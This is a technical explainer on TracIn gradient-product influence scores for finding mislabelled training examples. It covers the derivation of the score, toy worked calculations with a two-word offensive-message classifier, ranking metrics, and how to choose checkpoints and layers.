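# TracIn and gradient-product influence scores for finding mislabelled and covertly offensive training examples

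## Wrong labels, gradients and the question of influence

TracIn estimates how much each training example changed a machine-learning model's prediction on a chosen example. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues introduced it in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020). It multiplies the loss gradients of the training example and the chosen example, and adds up the products over the course of training. The resulting scores rank the training examples from those that helped the prediction most to those that worked against it. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues first tested the method on finding wrong labels. The same kind of ranking can help a reviewer find offensive messages labelled as harmless.

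Wrong labels are common, and checking for them by hand is slow. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) describes a full check of RVL-CDIP, the standard benchmark for document classification software, which has 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories. Seven student volunteers took roughly two years to go through it, and about 10.5% of the labels turned out to be wrong. Most datasets are never checked in full. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a program to look for errors in ten well-known datasets. In one of these, a set of 50 million sketches, the program flagged 6.8 million possible errors, of which crowd workers checked 2,500. The paper estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across the ten datasets. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports a much higher rate, with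 annotation errors in about 42% of the items examined in two datasets for translating English into formal logic.

A reviewer with a week to spend on a dataset that would take years has to decide where to look first.

### One step of training

Suppose a classifier sorts messages into offensive and harmless using only two words as evidence, "idiot" and "Tuesday". It has one numerical parameter for each word. It adds the parameters of the words present in a message and turns the sum $s$ into a probability that the message is offensive, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. Before training, both parameters are 0, so every message gets a probability of 0.5.

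The loss measures how badly the model does on one example. Here it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label, so it is 0.69 when that probability is 0.5 and close to 0 when it is near 1.

The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Message A, "you idiot", is labelled offensive, and its gradient is (−0.5, 0). The first entry is negative because increasing the "idiot" parameter would lower the loss. The second is zero because the message doesn't contain "Tuesday", so that parameter doesn't affect the loss. This is called a per-example gradient because it comes from the loss on a single example.

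Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, takes an example and moves the parameters a little way against its gradient:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \nabla \ell(w_t, z_t)$$

$w_t$ denotes the parameters at step $t$, $z_t$ the example, $\ell$ the loss, $\nabla \ell$ its gradient, and $\eta_t$ the learning rate, which scales the step. With a learning rate of 1, which is large but keeps the arithmetic simple, the step on A moves the parameters to (0.5, 0) and A's loss falls from 0.69 to 0.47.

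The model next trains on message B, "see you Tuesday, idiot", which an annotator marked harmless by mistake. Its loss is 0.97 and its gradient is (0.62, 0.62), so the parameters move to (−0.12, −0.62). B's loss falls to 0.39, but A's rises to 0.76, which is higher than before any training.

TracIn uses gradients to estimate how much training on one example raised or lowered the loss on another over a whole training run, without measuring the loss before and after every step. If A is the query example, the one whose prediction somebody wants to explain, then B is an opponent of A because training on B raised A's loss. B is also a proponent of itself because the same step lowered B's own loss.

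Real training differs mostly in scale. Each step averages the gradients of a small group of examples, called a minibatch, and the run goes through the data many times. One full pass is an epoch. Pruthi and colleagues trained a network on the 50,000 pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard image set with ten classes, in minibatches of 1,000 for 270 epochs, or 13,500 steps. Storing the parameters at every step would be wasteful, so people save a copy at intervals. Each saved copy is a checkpoint, and anyone who has it and the data can recompute an example's gradient at that point in the run.

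### Which labels count as wrong

B is an easy case, since any careful reader would call it offensive. A mislabelled example is one whose recorded label differs from the one a careful reviewer would give. The cause of the error matters a good deal for finding it.

Some labelling errors are random, as when a tired annotator clicks the wrong button. Experimenters imitate these errors by altering labels on purpose. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, replace a label with one of the other classes, each equally likely. They also use "pair-flip" noise, which moves every altered label to the next class in the list. This crudely imitates annotators who keep confusing one class with another.

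Real errors look more like those of the confused annotators. Of the 3,878 "letters" that Larson and Leach relabelled, 83.9% were memos; the dataset's makers had never published a rule for telling letters from memos. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) lists other sources of error, including hand-written labelling rules and labels scraped from search engines. A faulty rule makes the same mistake on every example it matches. The equivalent in a collection of messages is a group of annotators who all miss the same kind of insult.

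Systematic errors are also harder to detect. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that compares the pattern of each example's gradient with the average pattern of every class. On models trained for 40 epochs, the number of examples it flagged was 78–98% of the true number of errors when labels had been altered at random, but only 43–73% for human annotators' real errors on CIFAR-10. A good result on random errors is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work well on a dataset that people labelled.

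Some examples have no single right label. George and colleagues imagine an input that belongs to one class with probability 99% and to another with probability 1%, and an example of it that carries the rarer label. They use a threshold to decide whether such an example is mislabelled, but concede that this may be unsuitable when underrepresented cases are the point of interest. Hate speech poses a more basic problem because, as *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) notes, the "true" label may differ between annotators.

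Changing the label fixes only some of the examples a reviewer will find, because many have no clear replacement label. Northcutt and colleagues showed each suspected error to five workers and counted the label as wrong if fewer than three backed it. Among film reviews labelled positive or negative, 725 failed that test, but the workers agreed on the opposite label for only 173. In RVL-CDIP, 3.84% of pages have a wrong label and a clear replacement, while another 5.17% fit none of the 16 categories and 1.49% fit more than one.

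### Why training accuracy hides the errors

Comparing a trained model's predictions with the labels can miss mislabelled examples, because the model may have learned to fit the wrong labels. With parameters of 3 for "idiot" and −6 for "Tuesday", the toy classifier gives A a 95% probability of being offensive and B a 5% probability. Both predictions match the recorded labels, so training accuracy is perfect. "Tuesday" has nothing to do with offence, but training used its parameter to fit B's wrong label. The model will therefore classify any later insult that mentions Tuesday as harmless.

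Large networks have enough free parameters to memorise wrong labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained an image network of about 1.6 million parameters on CIFAR-10 pictures with entirely random labels. It reached 100% accuracy on the training set but 9.78% on new pictures, about what guessing would achieve with ten classes. Networks also memorise wrong labels at more ordinary error rates. Pruthi and colleagues changed 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels, and their network still scored 99.6% on the training data, where a model that had fitted none of the wrong labels would have scored about 90%. Its accuracy on test pictures fell from 93.4% to 87.0%.

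Networks don't always fit their training data this closely. Their smaller network for handwritten digits, also trained with 10% of labels changed, reached 89.9% accuracy on its training set.

How well a model's predictions reveal wrong labels also depends on the stage of training. Li and colleagues found that after two epochs on CIFAR-10, the share of predictions that differed from their labels was within 2.6 percentage points of the share of labels that were wrong. After 40 epochs, predictions differed from at most 1.9% of the labels, although between 8% and 58% were wrong. The usual explanation is that a network learns the regularities of the data first and fits the exceptions later, which is one reason to keep early checkpoints. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports a counterexample on arithmetic tasks, where networks trained on the full training set at each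 step fitted the wrong labels before the right ones.

### Two questions about influence

If the trained model predicts the wrong labels in its training data, the reviewer needs other evidence of how each example affected the model, and can ask two different questions about that effect.

A reviewer can use influence scores to investigate which training examples pushed the model towards a particular prediction. Suppose the model classifies an offensive message as harmless. The reviewer can use that message, with the label harmless, as the query and look for its proponents, the training examples that pushed the model towards that label. This is most useful for covert offences, which contain no overtly toxic wording for a filter to catch.

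A network's prediction on one example can depend heavily on a single training example. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) trained 2,000 networks on random subsets of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and compared the networks that had seen a given picture with those that hadn't. They found 1,462 test pictures, about 3% of the test set, whose predictions depended heavily on particular training pictures, and 1,298 of these depended heavily on just one.

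The other question is which examples the model had to learn individually. Feldman and Zhang call this memorisation and define it, for an example with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, as

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{model trained with } i \text{ predicts } y_i \text{ on } x_i] - \Pr[\text{model trained without } i \text{ predicts } y_i \text{ on } x_i]$$

If 95% of training runs that include B predict its label, and only 5% of the runs without it do, B scores 0.90. The high score means that the rest of the data provides little basis for labelling B harmless. This score is also called self-influence because it measures an example's influence on its own prediction. TracIn has its own version, which uses a training example as its own query and needs only one training run with saved checkpoints, whereas Feldman and Zhang needed thousands of runs. Influence functions, an older technique, use calculus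 to estimate what would happen if one example counted slightly more or less.

Not all memorised examples are errors. About 32% of ImageNet's training pictures scored 0.3 or more, and removing them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for removing a random set of the same size. Many were rare but correct pictures that helped the model with other rare pictures. In *SoK*, a survey of memorisation, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) go further and describe mislabelled examples and useful rare ones as statistically indistinguishable at training time. It is therefore better to inspect an example with a high self-influence score before deciding whether to delete it.

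Systematic errors cause the opposite problem. If a hundred memos are all labelled "letter" and one is removed, the model can still learn the same mistake from the other ninety-nine, so by the definition above none of them needs much memorising. Larson and Leach found that a model trained on RVL-CDIP learns the erroneous convention and gives the wrong labels high confidence. For such errors, a reviewer does better with the first question and a query whose label someone has checked.

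### Scoring a ranked list

Whichever question produced it, a ranking is more useful when the errors are nearer the top. Suppose a score ranks ten training messages from most to least suspicious, and a careful reader finds wrong labels at ranks 1, 3 and 8.

| Rank | Label | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 2 | right | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.67 | 0.67 |
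| 4 | right | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 5 | right | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 6 | right | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 7 | right | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 9 | right | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 10 | right | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Precision at k is the share of the first k items that are errors. A reviewer who stops after five items has found two errors, so precision at 5 is 0.40. Recall at k is the share of all errors that appear in the first k items. The reviewer has found two of the three errors, so recall at 5 is 0.67.

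Both numbers change with the stopping point, whereas AUROC and AUPRC summarise the whole ranking. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly picked error ranks above a randomly picked correct label. Three errors and seven correct labels make 21 pairs, of which the list has 15 in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.71. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A common way to compute it is to average the precision at each error's rank, which here gives (1.00 + 0.67 + 0.38) / 3, or 0.68. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) explains that a random order gives an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the data, whereas the chance level of AUPRC is the error rate, which is 0.30 in this list.

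They also warn that ROC plots can make a method look better than it is when errors are rare. If 100 of 10,000 examples are mislabelled, a cut-off that catches 80 of them while flagging a tenth of the correctly labelled examples looks respectable on an ROC plot. But a reviewer would have to check 1,070 flagged examples to find those 80 errors, a precision of about 7%.

AUPRC is not always the better measure for rare errors, although many people have concluded that it is. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove this in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. The two measures differ in how much weight they give to mistakes at different heights in the list. Swapping ranks 2 and 3 in the table, which moves the error up one place, raises AUROC by 0.05 and AUPRC by 0.11. Swapping ranks 7 and 8 also raises AUROC by 0.05, but raises AUPRC by only 0.02. AUPRC's weights are therefore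 a better fit for a reviewer who will read only the top of the list, and precision at the planned stopping point is simpler still. McDermott and colleagues also demonstrate a drawback of this weighting, which is that AUPRC favours improvements in groups where positives (here, wrong labels) are common. If annotators slipped often in one class and seldom in another, a method chosen for its AUPRC may do well on the first and badly on the second.

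## How the gradient-product score is derived

Pruthi and colleagues start with a score that accounts exactly for every change in the query's loss but is hard to compute. They then approximate it until they can compute it from only gradients and saved checkpoints. Each approximation adds an assumption, and some of these assumptions hold better than others in practice.

### The idealised score

Write $z$ for a training example and $z'$ for the query, and suppose that each training step uses a single example. The idealised score is the total amount by which the query's loss fell in the steps that used $z$:

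$$\text{TracInIdeal}(z,z')=\sum_{t:\,z_t=z}\left[\ell(w_t,z')-\ell(w_{t+1},z')\right]$$

Each term subtracts the loss after the step from the loss before it, so proponents have positive scores and opponents negative ones. Earlier work on influence called them "helpful" and "harmful". Pruthi and colleagues preferred neutral words because the query may itself be mislabelled, in which case an example that lowers its loss helps the model make a mistake.

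Message A can serve as the query for the two training steps described earlier, which used a learning rate of 1. Training on A lowered A's loss from 0.693 to 0.474, so A's score is 0.219. Training on B then raised A's loss to 0.756, so B's score is −0.282. The two scores add up to −0.063, which is A's loss before both steps minus its loss after them.

That agreement holds for any number of steps and examples. Pruthi and colleagues state it as a lemma, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $T$ the number of steps:

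$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{TracInIdeal}(z_i,z')=\ell(w_0,z')-\ell(w_T,z')$$

Each training step uses exactly one example, so summing the scores of all the examples counts each step once. The loss after one step is the loss before the next, so the intermediate losses cancel and only the first and last remain.

The lemma fixes the total, but each example's share depends on the order of the examples. *Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, 2023) considers a case in which two training examples each halve the query's loss. If the loss starts at 100, the first example lowers it to 50 and gets a score of 50, and the second lowers it to 25 and gets a score of 25. Reversing the order would swap the scores.

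The idealised score also does not estimate what would happen if someone removed an example and retrained the model. *Reciprocity in Machine Learning* (2022) makes this distinction and describes TracIn as a measure of what an example actually contributed during training. Removing an early example would change the parameters at every later step, which would change the effect of every later example. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) contrasts TracIn with SOURCE, which does follow an example's effect through later training.

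The derivation also assumes that the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, does not use momentum. Many optimisers do use it, so each step carries over part of the previous steps. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* that a step can be attributed to a single example only if training uses one example at a time and no momentum.

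### From loss changes to gradient products

To compute the idealised score, somebody has to choose the query before training starts and record its loss at every step. Gradients offer a way round this. If a step is small, the loss near $w_t$ is close to a flat slope, and the gradient gives its steepness in each direction:

$$\ell(w_{t+1},z')\approx\ell(w_t,z')+\nabla\ell(w_t,z')\cdot(w_{t+1}-w_t)$$

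This is a first-order approximation. Write $g_t(z)$ for the gradient of the loss on $z$ at the parameters $w_t$. Under plain stochastic gradient descent the parameter change $w_{t+1}-w_t$ is $-\eta_t\,g_t(z_t)$. Substituting that and rearranging gives

$$\ell(w_t,z')-\ell(w_{t+1},z')\approx\eta_t\,g_t(z_t)\cdot g_t(z')$$

The drop in the query's loss is roughly the learning rate times the gradient product. The sign makes sense geometrically: moving against an example's gradient lowers that example's loss, so if two gradients point in similar directions, a step on one example lowers the loss on both. TracIn adds up these estimates over the steps that used $z$:

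$$\text{TracIn}(z,z')=\sum_{t:\,z_t=z}\eta_t\,g_t(z)\cdot g_t(z')$$

The approximation ignores the curvature of the loss, so its error grows with the square of the step size. For the first step on A, the gradient is (−0.5, 0) and its product with itself is 0.25. With a learning rate of 1, the estimated drop is 0.25 and the actual drop is 0.219, an overestimate of 14%. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimated drop is 0.0250 and the actual drop is 0.0247, an overestimate of about 1%.

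Steps in real training are usually small enough for the first-order estimate of the loss change to be fairly close. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) found that the estimate for a step was generally within 10% of the true value on GPT-2, an early language model. Adding a curvature term brought the error below 4%.

The substitution for the parameter change is a bigger problem, because most people now train large models with Adam or a similar optimiser instead of plain gradient descent. These optimisers add momentum and divide each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. If the first example in a run has the gradient (0.5, 0.1), plain gradient descent moves the first parameter five times as far as the second, while Adam moves both by the same amount. The gradient product therefore no longer estimates the effect of the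 step.

Pruthi and colleagues note that the formula for the parameter change should be altered for other optimisers, but expect the practical form of the score to stay the same. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, tested how much the optimiser matters by comparing scores with the actual loss changes from single Adam steps. Plain gradient products correlated at 0.84 with the true changes, while a version that used Adam's own update reached 0.999. The plain product is therefore usable under Adam but noticeably less accurate, and its accuracy varied with the learning rate.

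### Dividing up a minibatch

When a training step uses a minibatch, the query's loss changes once for the whole batch, and the idealised score has no obvious way to divide that change among the examples.

An equal split is the simplest way to divide the change in loss among a minibatch's members, but Hammoudeh and Lowd explain that it cannot separate the members that lowered the loss from those that raised it. Suppose A and B form a minibatch at the start of training, when both parameters are 0. A's gradient is (−0.5, 0) and B's is (0.5, 0.5), so the average is (0, 0.25). The "idiot" parameter therefore doesn't change, and neither does the loss on the query "you idiot". An equal split would give both messages a score of zero, although they pushed the parameter in opposite directions.

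The first-order approximation solves the problem because the gradient of a minibatch is an average of separate gradients. The estimated loss change is therefore a sum with one term for each member, and each member receives its own term. For a minibatch $B_t$ of $b$ examples, the score becomes

$$\text{TracIn}(z,z')=\sum_{t:\,z\in B_t}\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,g_t(z)\cdot g_t(z')$$

With a learning rate of 1, A now gets 0.125 and B gets −0.125.

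One principled argument for the TracIn split is that it is exactly the Shapley value of the first-order loss change, as Wang and colleagues prove. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a group's result by averaging how much each member adds to every possible subset of the others. It is the only division that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions, such as equal shares for equally useful members and shares that add up to the whole. Under the first-order approximation, an example adds the same amount whichever other examples are present, so its average over subsets is that same amount.

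Plain gradient products leave out the interaction between an example and the rest of its minibatch, so a duplicate gets as much credit as it would alone. The second-order version includes a term for this interaction, which reduces the value of each copy when the minibatch contains many near-copies of an example.

### Summing over checkpoints

Even with gradients, TracIn requires the parameters at every step and a record of which examples each step used. In effect, somebody would have to replay the training run for each new query. The practical form, TracInCP, uses $k$ saved checkpoints with parameters $w_{t_1},\dots,w_{t_k}$:

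$$\text{TracInCP}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,g_{t_i}(z)\cdot g_{t_i}(z')$$

Pruthi and colleagues derive this formula from TracIn by assuming that training uses each example exactly once between consecutive checkpoints and that the learning rate stays constant between them. They then replace the parameters at the step where an example is used with those of the next checkpoint. The formula also drops $1/b$, which would shrink every score by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged.

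Saving a checkpoint after every epoch satisfies the assumption that each example is used once between checkpoints, but people often save fewer. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Pruthi and colleagues used one checkpoint every 30 epochs, so the network trained on each picture 30 times between checkpoints. They say the assumption matters only for keeping an approximate version of the lemma. A reviewer who wants a ranking doesn't need the lemma to hold, but shouldn't read such scores as shares of the total loss change.

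The checkpoint sum also changes the meaning of the score, because it includes every training example at each checkpoint, whether or not the neighbouring steps used it. Guu and colleagues call each term a hypothetical loss reduction, meaning how much the query's loss would have fallen if training had taken a step on $z$ from that checkpoint.

TracInCP has the advantage of always giving identical messages the same score, because it evaluates them at the same parameters. In step-by-step TracIn, two identical messages usually land in different minibatches, and their scores can differ by several orders of magnitude, according to Hammoudeh and Lowd. They regard TracInCP's score as closer to an example's expected influence, averaged over random training orders, and report that it outperforms the step-by-step score on many tasks.

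Under the hypothetical reading, people can also score examples that were never in the training set. The formula needs only a gradient at each checkpoint, and any labelled message has one. An example from outside the training set had no part in producing the checkpoints, so its score describes only a step that training could have taken. A reviewer can test a correction in the same way, by computing a training message's score under a different label before changing the dataset.

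If the query also lacks a label, Liu and Pruthi (2021), in *TracIn*, replace the gradient of its loss with the gradient of the model's prediction score for a chosen class. Gradient descent moves against the training gradient, so a positive product then means that a training step on the example would have lowered that score. The sign therefore has to be flipped before the usual descriptions of positive and negative scores apply.

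### Similarity of inputs times similarity of errors

A gradient can have millions of entries, which makes it hard to see why one product is large and another small. For a linear layer, the basic building block of a neural network, the product splits into two simpler parts. Such a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of parameters $W$ to produce outputs $s=Wx$. Let $\delta$ be the error signal, the rate at which the loss changes with each of those outputs. The gradient for $W$ is the table of all products between an entry of $\delta$ and an entry of $x$, written $\delta x^\top$. Multiplying two such tables entry by entry and adding up the results gives

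$$\nabla_W\ell(z)\cdot\nabla_W\ell(z')=(x\cdot x')\,(\delta\cdot\delta')$$

The first factor measures how similar the two examples' inputs to the layer are, and the second measures how similar their error signals are. In a two-class classifier, the error signal is a single number, the predicted probability minus the label (0 or 1). It is positive if the prediction is too high and negative if it is too low.

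A score is therefore strongly positive when the inputs are alike and the model errs on both in the same direction. It is strongly negative when the inputs are alike and the errors are opposed. It is close to zero when the inputs have little in common, or when the model already predicts either label with near certainty and so has almost no error left. (If the inputs themselves point in opposite directions, the sign flips, but this cannot happen in the many networks whose last layer receives only values of zero or more.)

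The last condition explains how a mislabelled example can go undetected. In the trained toy classifier with parameters 3 and −6, the error on B has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.05. B's gradient product with itself depends on the square of the error, so it is about a hundred times smaller than at the start of training. Checkpoints from earlier in the run still have the larger error.

With more than two classes, examples with different labels can be proponents of each other. Liu and Pruthi trace the prediction for a picture of a zucchini that a network confuses with a seatbelt. Pictures of other zucchinis are proponents, and pictures labelled "seatbelt" are opponents. A picture labelled "sunglasses" is also a proponent, because it shows a seatbelt.

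Error signals explain this. In a standard classifier, the error for each class is its predicted probability, with 1 subtracted for the labelled class. Suppose a query labelled zucchini gets probabilities of 0.2 for zucchini, 0.7 for seatbelt and 0.1 for sunglasses. Its error signal is then (−0.8, 0.7, 0.1). The following products use invented predictions for three training pictures.

| Label of training picture | Predicted probabilities | Error signal | Product with query's error signal |
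|---|---|---|---|
| Zucchini | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | −0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.54 |
| Seatbelt | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.1, −0.2, 0.1 | −0.21 |
| Sunglasses | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.7, −0.8 | 0.33 |

The model gives "seatbelt" too high a probability for both the sunglasses picture and the query. This shared error outweighs the difference in their labels, so correcting it on one picture also reduces the error on the other.

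Strong opponents, by contrast, tend to resemble the query but belong to another class. Pruthi and colleagues trained a classifier to sort Wikipedia articles into 14 categories. One query was the article on Manuel Azaña, a Spanish prime minister and president, which was labelled "office holder". The top three opponents, all labelled "artist", were articles on a Polish poet who was also a politician, an American pop singer described as a politician, and an Irish musician whose father was a politician.

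Before drawing up that list, they removed the training articles that the model misclassified. Those articles have large errors and hence large gradients, which made them strong proponents or opponents of many unrelated queries. Hammoudeh and Lowd explain more generally that a gradient product can be large because two gradients are aligned or because one of them is long, and that the lengths can vary by several orders of magnitude across a training set. A reviewer can't tell from a high score alone which of the two is responsible.

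In a network with many linear layers, the total gradient product is the sum of the layers' products. The factorisation also greatly reduces computation. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, but its product needs only two dot products of length 1,000. Wang and colleagues use this to compute first-order scores during training without forming any separate gradients. On GPT-2, this took hardly longer than ordinary training and was over 30 times faster than calculating each gradient individually. It also avoids the checkpoint approximation, but only for queries chosen before training.

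### A complete example

We can now score the two messages over two checkpoints. Suppose the classifier counts "Tuesday" as only 0.2 because it is a common word. Message A, "you idiot", then has the input (1, 0), and message B, "see you Tuesday, idiot", has the input (1, 0.2). A's label is 1, for offensive, and B's is wrongly 0. The query is a new message, "what an idiot", with the input (1, 0) and the correct label 1. The learning rate is 0.1, and the checkpoints have the parameters (0, 0) and (1, 0).

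At the first checkpoint, every message gets a probability of 0.5. At the second, all three messages have a sum $s$ of 1, which gives a probability of 0.731. The error for each message is its probability minus its label.

| Message | Label | Error at (0, 0) | Error at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.269 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.731 |
| Query | 1 | −0.5 | −0.269 |

The dot product of the query's input with A's is 1, and so is its dot product with B's. Only the errors separate the two scores:

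$$\text{A: }\;0.1\times\left[(-0.5)(-0.5)+(-0.269)(-0.269)\right]=0.1\times(0.250+0.072)\approx 0.032$$

$$\text{B: }\;0.1\times\left[(0.5)(-0.5)+(0.731)(-0.269)\right]=0.1\times(-0.250-0.197)\approx -0.045$$

A is a proponent of the correct label and B an opponent. For self-influence, each message serves as its own query. A has the same input and label as the query, so its self-influence is also 0.032. B's input has a dot product of 1.04 with itself, and its self-influence is

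$$0.1\times 1.04\times\left[0.5^2+0.731^2\right]\approx 0.082$$

B's score is about two and a half times A's. Most of it comes from the second checkpoint, because by then the model has learned to treat "idiot" as a sign of offence, which contradicts B's label. Self-influence is useful for finding wrong labels because an example whose label contradicts what the model has learned tends to score high.

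Suppose the query has the wrong label, 0, perhaps because a reviewer wants to know what pushed the model towards "harmless". The query's errors become 0.5 and 0.731, and the ranking reverses.

| Message | Score, query labelled offensive | Score, query labelled harmless | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.032 | −0.045 | 0.032 |
| B | −0.045 | 0.078 | 0.082 |

B now ranks first. A reviewer looking for wrong labels should therefore search the opponents if the query is labelled correctly and the proponents if it is mislabelled.

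Rescoring B with its label changed to 1 gives 0.032, the same as A, so the corrected message would support the right prediction. Even with its wrong label, B can slightly support a correct prediction. For the harmless message "see you Tuesday", with the input (0, 0.2) and the label 0, B scores about 0.002 because both messages contain "Tuesday" and are labelled harmless. A scores zero because the only word it shares with this query is "you", which the classifier ignores. How well a query reveals B's error therefore depends on whether the query contains the word that makes B's label wrong.

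### Checking the approximations

Pruthi and colleagues compared the first-order estimate for the whole minibatch with the actual change in the query's loss at a training step. They used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and a network with three hidden layers and about 240,000 parameters. The network was small enough for them to calculate scores at every training step using all the parameters. For 100 test images, the correlation between the estimates and the actual changes in loss was 0.978.

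This is good evidence for the first-order approximation on a small network. The comparison uses only the total for each step, so it does not test how that total is divided among the examples in a minibatch.

They also found that, when only one checkpoint was kept, one from the middle of training approximated the full score better than the last one did. The loss gradients are tiny once training has converged, so the final model carries little information about how training proceeded. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, likewise warns that restricting the sum to selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

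Guu and colleagues tested the scores in a harder setting, on a language model with 3 billion parameters, of which they trained only a small part. They used scores from 20 training runs to predict how the loss on test examples would change over 10 new runs with different selections of training data. They then compared the predicted and actual order of the final losses using rank correlation, where 1 means a perfectly predicted order. The two tasks were COPA, which involves choosing the more plausible continuation of a sentence, and RTE, which involves deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

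| Method | COPA | RTE |
|---|---|---|
| TracInCP, 10 checkpoints | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| TracInCP, every step | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Idealised score, from actual loss changes | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Simfluence model with interactions | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Using every step instead of 10 checkpoints made almost no difference, but replacing the hypothetical loss reductions with actual ones made a large difference, so Guu and colleagues attribute the gap to the gradient estimates. The optimiser may explain part of it, since they note that language models are usually trained with Adam or a related method, while TracInCP assumes plain gradient descent. The further gain in the last row comes from dropping the assumption that the effects of examples add up.

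Predicting the losses of a new training run is harder than ranking examples for a person to read, so an estimate that predicts losses poorly can still put mislabelled examples near the top of a list. But the near-zero correlation on RTE is a reason to use TracInCP scores for a fine-tuned language model to choose which examples to review, rather than to measure how much each example changed the loss.

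## Choosing checkpoints, layers and gradient scaling

Computing TracInCP requires choosing which checkpoints to load, which parameters to include and whether to correct for gradient length. Each choice can change which examples rank highest.

### Checkpoints

The toy classifier from the complete example above shows why checkpoint timing matters. Message A was labelled correctly and message B incorrectly. The table gives each message's gradient product with itself at that example's two checkpoints and at a later one, where the model has fitted both labels.

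| Parameters | A (right label) | B (wrong label) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.250 | 0.260 |
| (1, 0) | 0.072 | 0.556 |
| (3, −30) | 0.0022 | 0.0023 |

The two products are almost equal at the start. At the second checkpoint, B's product is nearly eight times A's. By the third, the model has fitted B's label with a large negative parameter for "Tuesday", and the difference has almost disappeared.

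Pruthi and colleagues recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, with more of them where it falls fastest. They advise against using checkpoints from the beginning of training, when the loss fluctuates, or from after convergence, when the gradients are tiny. On MNIST, checkpoints from periods of rapid improvement were more informative than the same number of evenly spaced ones.

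Even a good checkpoint can produce a ranking that over-represents some classes when used alone. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the top tenth of the ranking from epoch 30 contained more mislabelled deer and frogs, while the top tenth from epoch 150 contained more mislabelled trucks. Pruthi and colleagues think this is because the network learns different classes at different times. The learning-rate weights mattered much less than the choice of checkpoint, and weighting all checkpoints equally gave similar results.

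People who start from somebody else's pretrained model may have no checkpoints from the relevant training. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), which chooses examples for fine-tuning language models, created its own by training on a random 5% of the candidate data for four epochs and saving a checkpoint after each. Skipping this warm-up led to worse selections. If there is only time to process one checkpoint, the one with the lowest validation loss is a reasonable choice. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025) found that it worked better than the final checkpoint or the most accurate one.

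### Layers

Many people compute gradients for the last layer only, because it is small and the backward pass can stop there. BERT-base, a language model that people often fine-tune as a classifier, has 110 million parameters, but its last layer has only 1,536 weights when there are two classes.

Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, argue that the last layer is a poor choice for text. Their reason is what they call the cancellation effect. Suppose that half the training messages push a parameter up and the other half push it down by the same amount. The parameter barely moves, so it contributes little to what the model learns. Each message nevertheless has a large gradient there, which adds a large amount to its scores. Yeh and colleagues measure the problem for a group of parameters $W$ with the ratio

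$$C(W)=\frac{\sum_{c}\sum_{z}\eta_c\,\lVert\nabla_W\ell(w_c,z)\rVert}{\sum_{c}\lVert W_{c+1}-W_c\rVert}$$

where $c$ runs over the checkpoints and $z$ over the training examples. The numerator adds up the lengths of all the individual pushes, and the denominator is how far the parameters actually moved.

Cancellation is worst for parameters that nearly every example uses. The clearest case is biases, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs. In a small network for sorting news stories by topic, the cancellation ratio was 16,789 for the biases and 2,555 for the weights. The last layer has the same problem to a lesser degree because many examples share the features it uses. The average cosine similarity between two examples' gradients rose from 0.035 in the first layer to 0.23 in the last.

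Yeh and colleagues therefore use the first layer of a language model, the word embeddings. This is a table with one vector of parameters for each word in the vocabulary. It is large, with about 23 million parameters in BERT-base, but a message's gradient is zero for every word that the message does not contain. The gradient product then needs only the words that the two messages share:

$$\text{TracIn-WE}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\sum_{v\in z\cap z'}\nabla_{E_v}\ell(w_{t_i},z)\cdot\nabla_{E_v}\ell(w_{t_i},z')$$

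Here $E_v$ is the vector for word $v$, and the sign follows the convention that proponents have positive scores. A version that takes less computation keeps only the ten word positions with the largest gradients in each message.

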